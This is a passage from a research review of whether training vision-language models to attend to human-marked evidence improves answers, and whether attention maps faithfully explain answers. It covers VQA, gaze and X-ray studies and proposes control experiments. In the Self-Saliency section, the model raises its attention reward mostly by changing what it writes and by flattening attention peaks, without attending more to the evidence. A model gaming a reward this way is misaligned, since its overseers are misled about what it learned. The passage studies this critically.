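Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, which rearranges VQA v2 so that the common answers differ between training and testing. The most common answer to "What sport…" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that relies on the common training answers does badly. With human maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised UpDown's accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights instead gave 39.37%, which was no improvement. On VQA v2 itself, HINT raised accuracy only from 62.85% to 63.38%, and applying the loss to the attention weights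 raised it to 63.24%.

To explain why gradients worked and attention did not, the HINT paper masked boxes one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradient importance and 0.10 with attention weights. Training with HINT also raised the rank correlation between the model's gradients and human maps from −0.09 to 0.18.

Higher agreement did not improve every task. In image captioning, HINT raised the correlation with outlines of the named objects from 0.008 to 0.17. The caption score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a rearranged dataset and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard one.

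The VQA-CP results for each answer type also raise doubts about the explanation. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 45.21% to 67.27%. On questions with numerical answers, which often require finding and counting objects, accuracy fell from 11.96% to 10.61%. An earlier method that used no annotated regions and only discouraged answers based on the question alone had already raised yes-or-no accuracy to 65.49%.

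### Similar gains from irrelevant regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human maps caused the gain. They retrained HINT with three kinds of wrong target. The first inverted the human scores, so the most relevant boxes became the least important. The second gave each box a fixed random score, and the third drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs, and the rank correlation between the model's gradients and human maps.

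| Training target | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Correlation with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 40.1% | 84.0% | 0.011 |
| Human maps | 48.2% | 73.9% | 0.102 |
| Inverted human maps | 48.0% | 71.2% | −0.005 |
| Fixed random scores | 48.1% | 72.0% | 0.051 |
| Changing random scores | 48.1% | 71.9% | 0.057 |
| No regions, scores pushed to zero | 48.9% | 78.0% | −0.105 |

Training HINT on human maps gave the highest agreement, but training it on wrong targets gave practically the same test accuracy. The differences between HINT versions were not statistically significant. The version trained on human maps and each of the other versions were both right or both wrong on about 90 to 92% of questions.

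They found the same pattern with Self-Critical Reasoning, a related method by Wu and Mooney (2019). It penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does. Its accuracy was 49.1% with relevant regions and 49.1 to 49.2% with irrelevant or random ones.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set and less common in the test set. UpDown scored 41.1% on yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so reducing its bias towards "no" would raise the score even if it used the image no better. HINT raised this score to 65.2% with human maps and to about 67% with each wrong target.

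To test this explanation, they designed a loss that contains no information about the image. If $P$ is the model's scores for all possible answers and $A$ is the correct target, the loss is

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

where BCE, binary cross-entropy, measures the error in each score. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including that of the correct answer. Applied to just 1% of the training questions, this loss produced the 48.9% in the table's last row.

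If the methods work by weakening habits, they should lower accuracy where those habits are still useful, and they did. On ordinary VQA v2, where answer frequencies do not change between training and test, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on this dataset, but they also trained on the questions without human maps. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small gains when they did this, and a decline when they used only the questions with maps.

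These controls show that the published gains did not require human regions. They leave open whether depending on the evidence helps models, because HINT increased that dependence only slightly. Even with human maps, the most influential box was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, offer another reason why relevant regions may have helped so little. Grounding methods assume that the features for an annotated region contain the information needed to answer, but they often don't, because the detector has misidentified what is there. If a detector encodes a clock as a plate, training the model to rely on that region will not help it tell the time. Reich and Schultz found that grounding methods could be much more effective when the relevant information was present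 in both training and testing. Their argument implies that the older experiments underestimated how much relevant regions could help, but it does not contradict the finding about regularisation.

### Gaze from first-person video

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, trained newer models on video from head-mounted cameras, using 33 hours of recordings in which the wearers' gaze had also been tracked. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. Pani and Yang inserted an attention block between the image encoder and the language model, and penalised the difference between its attention $A$ and the wearer's gaze $G$:

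$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \| G) = \sum_i A_i \log\frac{A_i}{G_i}$$

The sum runs over image patches and is zero when the two maps are identical. The models need gaze only during training.

The share of the ten most attended patches that fell where the wearer had looked rose from 42% to 68%. For OpenFlamingo, one of five models tested, the similarity between predicted and reference descriptions of the next action rose from 0.653 to 0.751, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The other four models gained between 0.09 and 0.105.

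The full gain depended on the gaze penalty. Adding attention layers without gaze raised OpenFlamingo's score only to 0.670, and keeping the new block but setting the penalty to zero gave 0.632. The full gain also required a target that combined about six gaze points from 200 milliseconds. A target made from a single gaze point gave 0.651, no better than the original model. Pani and Yang suggest that a single point is noisy because the eye may be moving between fixations when the tracker records it.

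These comparisons do not show that the model needed the right gaze map for each clip. A head-mounted camera turns with the wearer, so gaze is probably often near the middle of the frame, and training with a smooth map from an unrelated clip might have given the model a similar preference for the middle. The benefit was also much smaller for describing a single still image, where the score rose from 0.690 to 0.701. Most of the VQA studies are closer to this task than to predicting actions from video.

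### A control with shuffled maps

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained one model on SALICON's human maps, which come from mouse movements, and a second on the same maps shuffled between images. Shuffling keeps the maps' smoothness and centre bias but removes their connection with individual images. Both models were vision transformers that classify images and take no text, so they are not vision-language models.

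The correctly matched maps raised agreement on all five scores that Knights used, compared with both the original model and the shuffled version. But half of the model's shift towards the human preference for looking at people and animals also occurred with maps from the wrong images. Attention per unit of area was higher on people and animals than on other objects by 0.021 in the original model, 0.025 in the shuffled version and 0.029 in the matched one, compared with 0.077 in humans.

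Classification accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, distorted and unusual photographs, with Bayes factors of 222, 243 and 89 strongly favouring no difference from the original model. Knights takes this as evidence that a model can attend more as people do without losing accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about whether such attention helps, because the training also penalised changes to the vector passed to the classifier, which left the model little room to classify better or worse.

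### Attention targets in reinforcement learning

More recent methods add attention targets to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) begins with ordinary training on annotated evidence boxes. Before it reasons, the model processes a special token whose attention should fall on those boxes. If $s$ is the share of this token's attention inside the boxes, the loss for one attention head is

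$$-0.8\log s - 0.2\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when $s$ is 80%. The method applies this loss to the last four layers.

The reinforcement stage then masks the annotated boxes to find the words in the response that depend most on the evidence, meaning those whose predicted probabilities change the most. A correct response earns an extra reward if the model attends to the image more than twice as much at those words as at the others.

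Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 45.5% on seven benchmarks before this training, 47.9% after reinforcement learning with the same 19,200 examples but no attention targets, and 51.3% with the full method. The masking identifies words that depend on the evidence. However, the reward counts attention to the whole image, so a model can earn it by attending to a fruit bowl while writing what a clock shows. The 3.4-point gain over training without attention targets combines the effects of the special token and the reward. Repeating the training with the boxes moved to irrelevant places would show how much their location contributes.

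### Rewarding attention to regions named in the reasoning

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* takes its attention targets from what the model writes, because annotated boxes can miss the evidence the model used. If the model writes "the clock is above the sink", it earns a reward for attending to the clock and the sink.

The method, called Self-Saliency, first splits the reasoning into steps and keeps those that describe something in the image. Grounding DINO then locates the objects named in each step. With $u$ as the set of patches inside those boxes and $a_p$ as the average attention from the words of the step to patch $p$, the score is

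$$\phi = \frac{\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{p\in u} a_p}{\max_p a_p}$$

The score compares average attention in the named region with attention at the most attended patch in the image. It uses only the two heads that Berger and colleagues had selected by their correlation with accuracy, both in layer 22.

They began with Qwen3-VL-8B and fine-tuned it on written reasoning. In the reinforcement stage it wrote eight responses to each of about 8,000 questions. The reward was

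$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{attention}} + R_{\text{match}} + R_{\text{judge}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

where the last three terms reward a response for matching the reference answer, for its rating by another language model and for following the required format.

Berger and colleagues compared the result with three earlier ways of steering attention. VGA needs no training and steers attention towards objects in the question while the model answers. Saliency-R1 and EASE train the model to direct its attention towards evidence boxes. EASE originally used boxes around phrases chosen by GPT, but its creators had not released that data, so Berger and colleagues trained it with the annotated boxes from Saliency-R1. The table gives averages over 25 benchmarks. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 7.

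| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Attention target | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.1 | 4.42 |
| VGA | Objects in the question | 61.2 | 4.48 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | None | 62.7 | 4.64 |
| EASE | Annotated boxes | 62.9 | 4.50 |
| Reinforcement learning, no attention reward | None | 63.5 | 3.68 |
| Saliency-R1 | Annotated boxes | 63.6 | 3.26 |
| Self-Saliency | Regions named in the reasoning | 64.3 | 3.02 |

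Most of the improvement over the original model, about 2.3 points, came from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the attention reward. The attention reward added another 0.8 points. Saliency-R1's annotated boxes added only 0.1.

Self-Saliency beat the version without an attention reward on 16 of 25 benchmarks and lost on the other nine. Its lead of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 0.4 if the benchmarks are treated as a random sample, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The reported error bars account for the choice of questions in each benchmark but not for variation between training runs.

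The comparison with Saliency-R1 is even less certain. Almost half of Self-Saliency's lead comes from one benchmark, MathVision, where it scored 41.5% and Saliency-R1 scored 33.9%, each with a standard error of nearly three points. Berger and colleagues also tuned the weight of their attention reward but left Saliency-R1's at its published value.

They did, however, test two alternatives to their target. One rewarded attention to a fixed rectangle in the middle of every image, and the other rewarded attention to objects named in the question. These rewards led to scores of 63.4 and 63.3, no better than training without an attention reward. A general shift of attention towards the centre therefore cannot explain the gain.

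### What changed during Self-Saliency training

The reward can rise if the model attends more to the objects it names, or if it names objects that it already attends to. To distinguish the two, Berger and colleagues ran the models from before and after the reinforcement stage on the same 200 passages of reasoning. Because the text was the same, any difference in the measurements must come from attention.

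| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, each model's own text | 230 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Size of the named regions, each model's own text | 53% of the image | 57% of the image |
| Attention share in named regions, two rewarded heads, same text | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Attention share in named regions, all heads in layer 22, same text | 61.2% | 62.1% |

The share of attention on named regions did not change in the two heads that determined the reward, though it rose slightly but significantly across the whole layer. As Berger and colleagues also conclude, the model mainly changed what it wrote. Its responses became shorter and referred to larger parts of the image.

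The reward can also rise without any change in that share, because the score divides by the highest attention in the image. In the nine-patch kitchen example, the two clock patches have weights of 0.20 and 0.15, and the attention sink in the corner has 0.30. The score is the mean of the clock weights, 0.175, divided by 0.30, or 0.58. If the sink drops to 0.20 and the difference spreads over the other background patches, the score rises to 0.88, although the clock still receives 35% of the attention. After training, the two heads attended less to the corners, and most of that attention moved to other parts of the border.

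Dividing by the average attention instead removes this effect. A model trained with that version of the reward scored 63.2, slightly below the model trained with no attention reward, so the way the score treats peaks may matter. But flattening the peaks cannot be enough to improve results by itself, because the reward for attending to a central rectangle used the original score and still brought no gain.

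A model could also benefit from writing shorter, broader descriptions. The rectangle does not test this, because it stays in the same place whatever the model writes. A better control would reward the model for naming large regions without measuring its attention, or would measure attention against the boxes from a different response.

### Controls for claims about attention training

To show that attending to the evidence improves answers, researchers need to compare models that differ only in where they were trained to attend. If they compare the trained model with the original, the difference also includes every other effect of training. The table lists controls for the main alternative explanations.

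| Control | Alternative explanation it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same training without the attention term | The extra data or practice helped | Berger and colleagues |
| Random or inverted regions | Any added penalty would help | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Targets taken from other images | Smooth or central maps would do as well | Knights |
| Attention measured on fixed text | The model changed what it wrote | Berger and colleagues |
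| Tests with both shifted and ordinary answer frequencies | The model only unlearned common answers | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Masking the evidence after training | The map changed but the answer does not depend on the region | Salamatian and colleagues |
| Several training runs | The better model was lucky | Shrestha and colleagues |

Masking is most informative when researchers also train a comparison model on the wrong target. In the chart study by Salamatian and colleagues, blacking out the places people had looked at hurt the gaze-trained model more than the answer-trained one. A third model, trained on gaze from other charts, would show whether the extra dependence on those places came from training on the correct gaze or on any gaze-like target. If the model trained on the correct gaze also answered more accurately than the third model over several runs, the location of the evidence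 would be the most likely reason.

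## Whether attention explains the answer

Training experiments show whether a model answers better after researchers change where it attends. People looking at an attention map usually have a different question, which is whether the model gave its answer because of the region the map highlights. Researchers began debating this in 2019 about text models much simpler than today's, and most later tests on images are versions of the tests used then.

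### The argument over text models

The models in that dispute typically classified texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network turned each word into a vector, a single attention layer gave each vector a weight, and a classifier used the weighted sum. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, they would agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them substantially would change the prediction.

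Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with how much the prediction changed when each word was left out in turn. For many texts, they also found alternative weights that highlighted quite different words but produced almost the same prediction.

The first test uses gradients and word removal as the standard, but these can miss important words too. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", removing either one may not change the prediction, because the other is enough to produce it. The correlations also rose when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that handled each word separately. A recurrent network's vector for one word carries information about neighbouring words, so a high weight on "film" may reflect the phrase "dreadful film".

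In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the single most attended item usually left the decision unchanged. When they removed items one by one, from most to least attended, it often took more removals to change the decision than when they ordered the items using gradients. They tested both orders on the same models and texts, so redundant words alone can't explain the difference. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

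Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that if other weights give the same prediction, the explanation isn't the only possible one, but the model still used the weights it had. For example, a model might be able to read the time from either a kitchen clock or the clock's reflection in a kettle, and answer "ten past four" both ways. If it read the clock, a map centred on the clock is correct. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, while a real model has to produce all its weights by one learned rule.

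They proposed stricter tests. One replaces the learned weights with uniform ones. On some of the datasets this hardly lowered accuracy, so attention had little to explain there. Another trains a whole second model $b$ to make the same predictions as the original model $a$ with attention as different as possible. It minimises

$$D(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

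where $D$ measures how far the predictions differ and KL how far the attention weights differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both models' weights to a simple network that reads each word separately. The original weights helped this network classify texts, and the second model's weights were much less useful. The original weights therefore held real information about which words matter.

This answers the argument from alternative weights, but not Serrano and Smith's result. Weights that help another network find useful words can still be poor indicators of which words determined a particular prediction.

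Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who argued against using human agreement to judge faithfulness, also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers would measure how closely a map matches what the model used, and for which models and inputs. This suits vision-language models better than a yes-or-no verdict because their results vary so much between tests.

### What changes for images

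Neighbouring patches of a photograph often contain nearly the same thing. If two patches of a clock face supply almost the same value vector, a head can shift its attention from one to the other and still pass on almost the same sum. In fact a head can have many different maps with exactly the same output, even without near-duplicates. A head outputs $\sum_j a_j v_j$, so changing each weight by $\delta_j$ has no effect on the output or on the total weight whenever

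$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 visual tokens, and each head's value vectors have 128 entries. Keeping the head's output and the sum of its weights fixed gives 129 equations in 576 unknowns. This leaves at least 447 independent ways to change the map without changing the output, as long as the changes are small enough to keep every weight positive. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) made this point about long texts in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. Such a head therefore always has alternative maps, and finding one is not evidence against the map the head produced. On this step, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is even stronger for images than for short texts.

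Redundancy also makes removal tests harder to interpret. If a model can tell the time from either half of the clock, hiding one half at a time doesn't change its answer, and both halves appear unimportant. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers on vision-language benchmarks change little when images lose fine detail, and that visual tokens become more alike in deeper layers. A test that hides one patch at a time will then underestimate the importance of many patches the model uses.

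The second complication is that an image encoder blends patches from all over the picture, much as the recurrent networks of 2019 blended neighbouring words. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, measured how this blending affects where important information is located. They corrupted an image, restored the original value of one token inside the encoder, and recorded how much of the lost output score this recovered. They correlated each token's effect with how much it overlapped the box around the object in question. The correlation was 0.062 in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In six larger vision-language models it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the type of corruption.

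One of their examples is a token that restored 72% of the score but had an overlap of only 0.049 with the box. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the token could have been in the middle of the object. Their overlap measure divides the shared area by the total area covered by the patch and box together, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores 0.05. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, and these are better evidence that information about an object can be stored in tokens at other positions. A map can then accurately show which tokens the model used and still mislead a viewer, who sees only what the image shows at those positions, such as a patch of wall.

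Attention sinks are a third difficulty, and deleting the most attended tokens to correct for them can make the map worse. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed every visual token that received more than 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In three models without sinks, 25 to 86% of the removed tokens were inside the target, so the maps became worse at locating it.

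Finally, the 2019 text models had one attention layer, and everything they classified passed through it. A vision-language model has hundreds of heads and also attends to text, so its answer can depend on words even when its visual attention is on the right object. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the contributions of image and text tokens within each head and found that text can dominate the choice of the next word even when visual tokens receive attention. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B described pictures, real objects and objects it had made up received nearly identical amounts of attention.

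### Attention and importance in chest X-rays

Hospitals might use attention heatmaps to reassure radiologists that a model has looked at the right part of a scan. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these maps show what the model's answer depends on. The models answered yes-or-no questions about X-ray findings such as an enlarged heart. The researchers greyed out one patch of the image at a time, usually from a grid of 256, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map of each patch's importance with a map of attention from the last text token, averaged over all heads in layers 10 to 20.

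Three of the models are versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model. They are the original and two that the researchers had fine-tuned, one in layers 15 to 19 and one in every layer. The table shows results on PadChest, a public set of X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around findings.

| Model | Rank correlation of attention and importance | Importance inside the box | Attention inside the box |
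|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, some layers tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

In the first four models, patches with more attention mattered slightly less to the answer. LLaVA-RAD is the exception, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any patch importance for attention to correlate with.

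Qwen3-VL's results show that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The model placed a fifth of its attention inside the radiologists' boxes, more than any other model in the table, so a radiologist comparing the maps by eye would probably trust its map most. But only 3% of the measured importance was inside those boxes.

Even a useful map can have a low correlation on this test. Suppose ten of the 256 patches decide the answer and the rest differ only by noise. A map that ranks those ten at the top and orders the rest at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.11. A weak positive correlation therefore doesn't rule out a map that finds the decisive patches. On a second set of X-rays, VinDr-CXR, the MedGemma models had correlations of 0.053 to 0.061. Sadanandan and Behzadan count this as another failure, which is too strong a reading. The negative correlations on PadChest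 are harder to reconcile with a useful map, although they are also small.

Other ways of making maps did no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured importance by the size of the change in either direction. Against this measure, raw attention, rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients all had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 in the MedGemma models. Integrated gradients doesn't use attention weights; it adds up gradients as the image changes from a blank to the original. Because such different methods all correlate negatively with the measure, the measure may be part of the problem. A grey square on the dark background of an X-ray is a conspicuous new object, and it could affect a model more than the same square over busy anatomy. When the researchers checked other fills, they never found a positive correlation, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't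 remove the redundancy problem.

They tested two older X-ray classifiers to check that their protocol can detect good maps. On a third dataset, where radiologists had outlined findings pixel by pixel, the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps located the findings clearly better than shuffled maps did. The researchers stress that no vision-language model placed more than 22% of its map inside these outlines, but that figure doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes, because one of the classifiers placed only 20.9% there.

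An average over images can also hide large differences between them. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that faithfulness varies with the input. If the correlation were 0.3 on half of the X-rays and −0.4 on the other half, the average would be −0.05, the same as for one of the MedGemma models. The maps would then be informative for half of the X-rays, but a user could not tell from the average which half. The change of sign between PadChest and VinDr-CXR is consistent with such variation, though radiologists also drew the boxes differently in the two datasets.

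### Whether the model needs the heads that look

Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged over every head in the middle layers, but only some heads attend to the relevant region. Researchers who select those heads usually test them in one of two ways. Some steer the heads towards a chosen region and check whether the answer changes to match, as Gandikota and Bau did with comic strips. Others stop the heads from attending to the image and check whether the answer gets worse. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both tests to the same heads.

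One study ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention each gave to a known target, and took the top 100. It repeated this in 12 ways, combining two kinds of question, two sets of pictures and three choices of which tokens' attention to measure: the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question's key phrase, or the tokens of the answer. When the same data was split in half, the two halves agreed on 96 to 99 of the 100 heads. A median of 84 heads stayed in the top 100 when the pictures changed, 55 when the kind of question changed, and 49 when the choice of tokens changed. Which heads appear to look at the evidence therefore depends largely on the method used to find them.

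For the steering test, each image was a grid of four photographs, and each photograph corresponded to one answer option. Kadir and Sonntag forced the selected heads towards the photograph for the correct option $c$, then towards the one for a wrong option $d$, and computed

$$P(c \mid \text{steer to } c) - P(c \mid \text{steer to } d).$$

A high value means the heads can shift the answer towards whatever they attend to. None of the 12 sets of heads did this significantly better than random heads from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them is not very informative.

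This weakens the evidence from the comic strips, because Gandikota and Bau compared their heads with only one random set. Steering still shows that attention can affect the answer, because forcing the attention of 100 heads towards a place changes what the model writes. But many other sets of heads might have had the same effect, so steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on the selected ones. In a separate group of pointing tasks, random heads had 73% of the selected heads' effect, so the selected heads had some advantage there.

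The masking test separated the sets much better. Kadir and Sonntag asked which of four things a photograph showed, and blocked the 100 heads from attending to any part of it. They measured how much the correct option's probability dropped, then subtracted the drop when the photograph showed something else entirely, to remove general damage. Sets of heads chosen by attention from a phrase such as "the truck" in "Find the truck" scored about 0.12 and beat all 250 random sets, which scored close to zero. Sets designed to cause general damage, including whole layers and attention-sink heads, scored at most 0.025. No set chosen by attention from the last prompt token beat its random sets.

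So the model did need some of the heads that attend to what a question names. This is evidence in favour of attention maps, provided they come from the right tokens. The choice of token may also matter for the X-ray results, since Sadanandan and Behzadan measured attention from the last text token. But they didn't select heads, so the failure of last-token head sets in one general-purpose model doesn't show that using another token would have made the medical maps better.

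*Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that captions became worse and more generic as it removed the 5, 10 and then 50 heads that contributed most to vision. A decline like this shows that the heads matter for captioning. Only a comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layers can show that they matter more than other heads in those layers.

### Making attention uniform

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, used a counterpart of Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weights test to study how vision-language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Each picture shows a group of shapes with one odd one out, which differs in either shape or colour. Four solved examples show which attribute counts. In the middle layers, the tokens of each example's answer attended strongly to the correct odd shape in that example's picture.

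Wang and Li then replaced the models' attention to the image tokens with a uniform distribution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Four examples, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 45.2% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 43.6% | 78.5% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.6% | 72.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

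In the first three models, uniform attention removed between 75 and 99% of the gain from the examples, so where these models attend in a picture strongly affects their answers. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, attention could therefore help explain the answers here, unlike in the text datasets where uniform weights worked almost as well.

The fourth model's result suggests that the intervention also does general damage. A model that only lost the benefit of the examples would fall back to about 48%, so a score of zero more likely means that it stopped giving usable answers. Kang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they redistributed sink attention in every head. Uniform attention could also keep a model from using the image it is asked about, whether or not it has learned from the examples. Testing the models with uniform attention and no examples would separate these effects.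 If accuracy stayed near 45%, the original drop would come from losing the benefit of the examples. If accuracy fell well below that, uniform attention would also be impairing abilities that don't depend on the examples.

The experiment also provides little evidence about any single map. It shows that spreading attention evenly works worse than the model's own attention, which would be true even if half of the heads attended to irrelevant places.

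### Masking what a trained grounder attends to

Some models have an extra module that learns to find visual evidence, and its attention map performs far better on a masking test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds such a module, called a visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B. The model first writes what to check in the image. The grounder uses that sentence to guide its attention over the image and passes 32 vectors back to the model, which then continues its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer received a small extra reward if the grounder's attention resembled the map of a separate image-text model.

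Zhu and colleagues masked the regions with the most grounder attention and reran V\*Bench. Accuracy fell by 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points. Ordinary attention maps did less well in similar tests in *AnswerMap* and in the study by Mann and colleagues.

The gap of more than 40 points is strong evidence that the grounder finds what the questions are about, but weaker evidence that the main model relies on the grounder to answer them. The objects in V\*Bench are so small that random masks usually miss them, and almost any model would fail if they were hidden. The main model also receives the whole picture directly. A map from an outside object detector might pass the same test even though it played no part in producing the answer.

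A more direct test would hide the region from the grounder but leave it visible to the main model, and then do the reverse. If only the first change made the answer wrong, the answer would depend on what the grounder passes on. This result would apply only to models with a grounder, not to the attention heads of an ordinary Qwen3-VL, which nobody trained to produce a readable map.

### Attention-based methods against newer ones

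Attention weights can also be used to compute a better map, as in rollout and gradient-weighted relevance. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) compares such methods with newer ones designed for vision-language models. It first argues that the usual deletion test is unreliable for these models. If a model can answer "Is there a tennis racket?" from the text alone, deleting the racket from the image doesn't change the answer, so a map that correctly marks the racket scores badly.

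Ky and colleagues ranked eight methods and a random baseline by how well each identified the important parts of the image, and again by how well each identified the important words of the prompt. The two rankings were unrelated (rank correlation −0.06). They take this as proof that the tests contradict each other, but the tests may be consistent, since some methods could be good for images and others for text.

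Their alternative measures how much the model needs the highlighted patches and the highlighted words together. Let $f$ be the model's confidence in its answer with everything present, $f_I$ its confidence without the highlighted patches, $f_T$ without the highlighted words, and $f_{IT}$ without either. The score is

$$S = f_{IT} - f_I - f_T + f.$$

If the model needs both the image and the text, removing either one lowers its confidence from 1 to 0, and $S = 0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$. If it uses only the text, $S = 0 - 1 - 0 + 1 = 0$. Ky and colleagues average $S$ over different amounts of removed material and combine the result with a version of the score that adds the highlighted parts to a blank input.

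The new score does not fully solve the problem Ky and colleagues began with, because a correct map can still score lower than a random one when the evidence is redundant. If either the picture or the text is enough by itself, removing one leaves the confidence at 1 and removing both lowers it to 0, so $S = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$. A random map that removed nothing important would score $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$. The score is best suited to questions that require both picture and text, and they chose three datasets designed to limit answers from text alone.

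The table gives the average score across LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B. It also gives the lead over random maps, statistically adjusted for differences between models, datasets and questions.

| Method | Score | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input times gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
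| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Token activation map | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

The three methods that use attention rank highest. AttnLRP takes the answer's score and passes it back through every layer, dividing it among the inputs according to how much each contributed. LLaVA-CAM and token activation maps, both designed for vision-language models, barely beat random maps. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two methods mostly mark prominent objects, so their maps look plausible to people but don't show how the model combined the picture with the question.

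AttnLRP and gradient-weighted relevance use much more than attention weights, so their success does not support using raw attention maps, which the comparison did not test. Rollout is more relevant because it uses only the weights, and it did as well as AttnLRP. This suggests that the weights of all layers together contain information that a single layer's map may lack. But the leads are small compared with the variation between questions, which has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

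Other tests rank the methods differently. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods, including its own, on MMStar, one of the datasets that Ky and colleagues used. In its deletion test, a lower score means that removing the highlighted parts of the image hurt the model more. Rollout (0.370) and AttnLRP (0.367) did worse than four other methods, which scored between 0.303 and 0.344. When the test added the highlighted parts to an empty image, so that a higher score was better, rollout came fourth with 0.681. It came first on a set of visual puzzles. But when the MMStar test covered image and text together, rollout fell to 0.537, the second-lowest score, and AttnLRP reached 0.693.

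That last result conflicts with Ky and colleagues' joint measure, on which rollout did well. Rollout also did poorly in the X-ray study, where its highest point fell inside the radiologists' outlines only 0.3% of the time. The tests differ in what they remove and what they count as success, so a claim that one method is "the most faithful" holds only for the test and models used.

### Whether maps help people predict a model's answers

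A map that isn't perfectly faithful can still be useful if it helps people know when to trust a model. *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) tested this by asking people to predict whether a VQA model would answer a question correctly and which answer it would give. Showing participants attention maps or Grad-CAM maps did not improve their predictions on either task. Seeing the model's actual answer after each guess did help, so people could learn to predict the model from its past answers.

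A later experiment had a more favourable result. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) found that explanations helped people predict whether a model was right, especially when it was wrong. Participants saw several kinds of explanation together, including text, so it is unclear how much the attention maps contributed.

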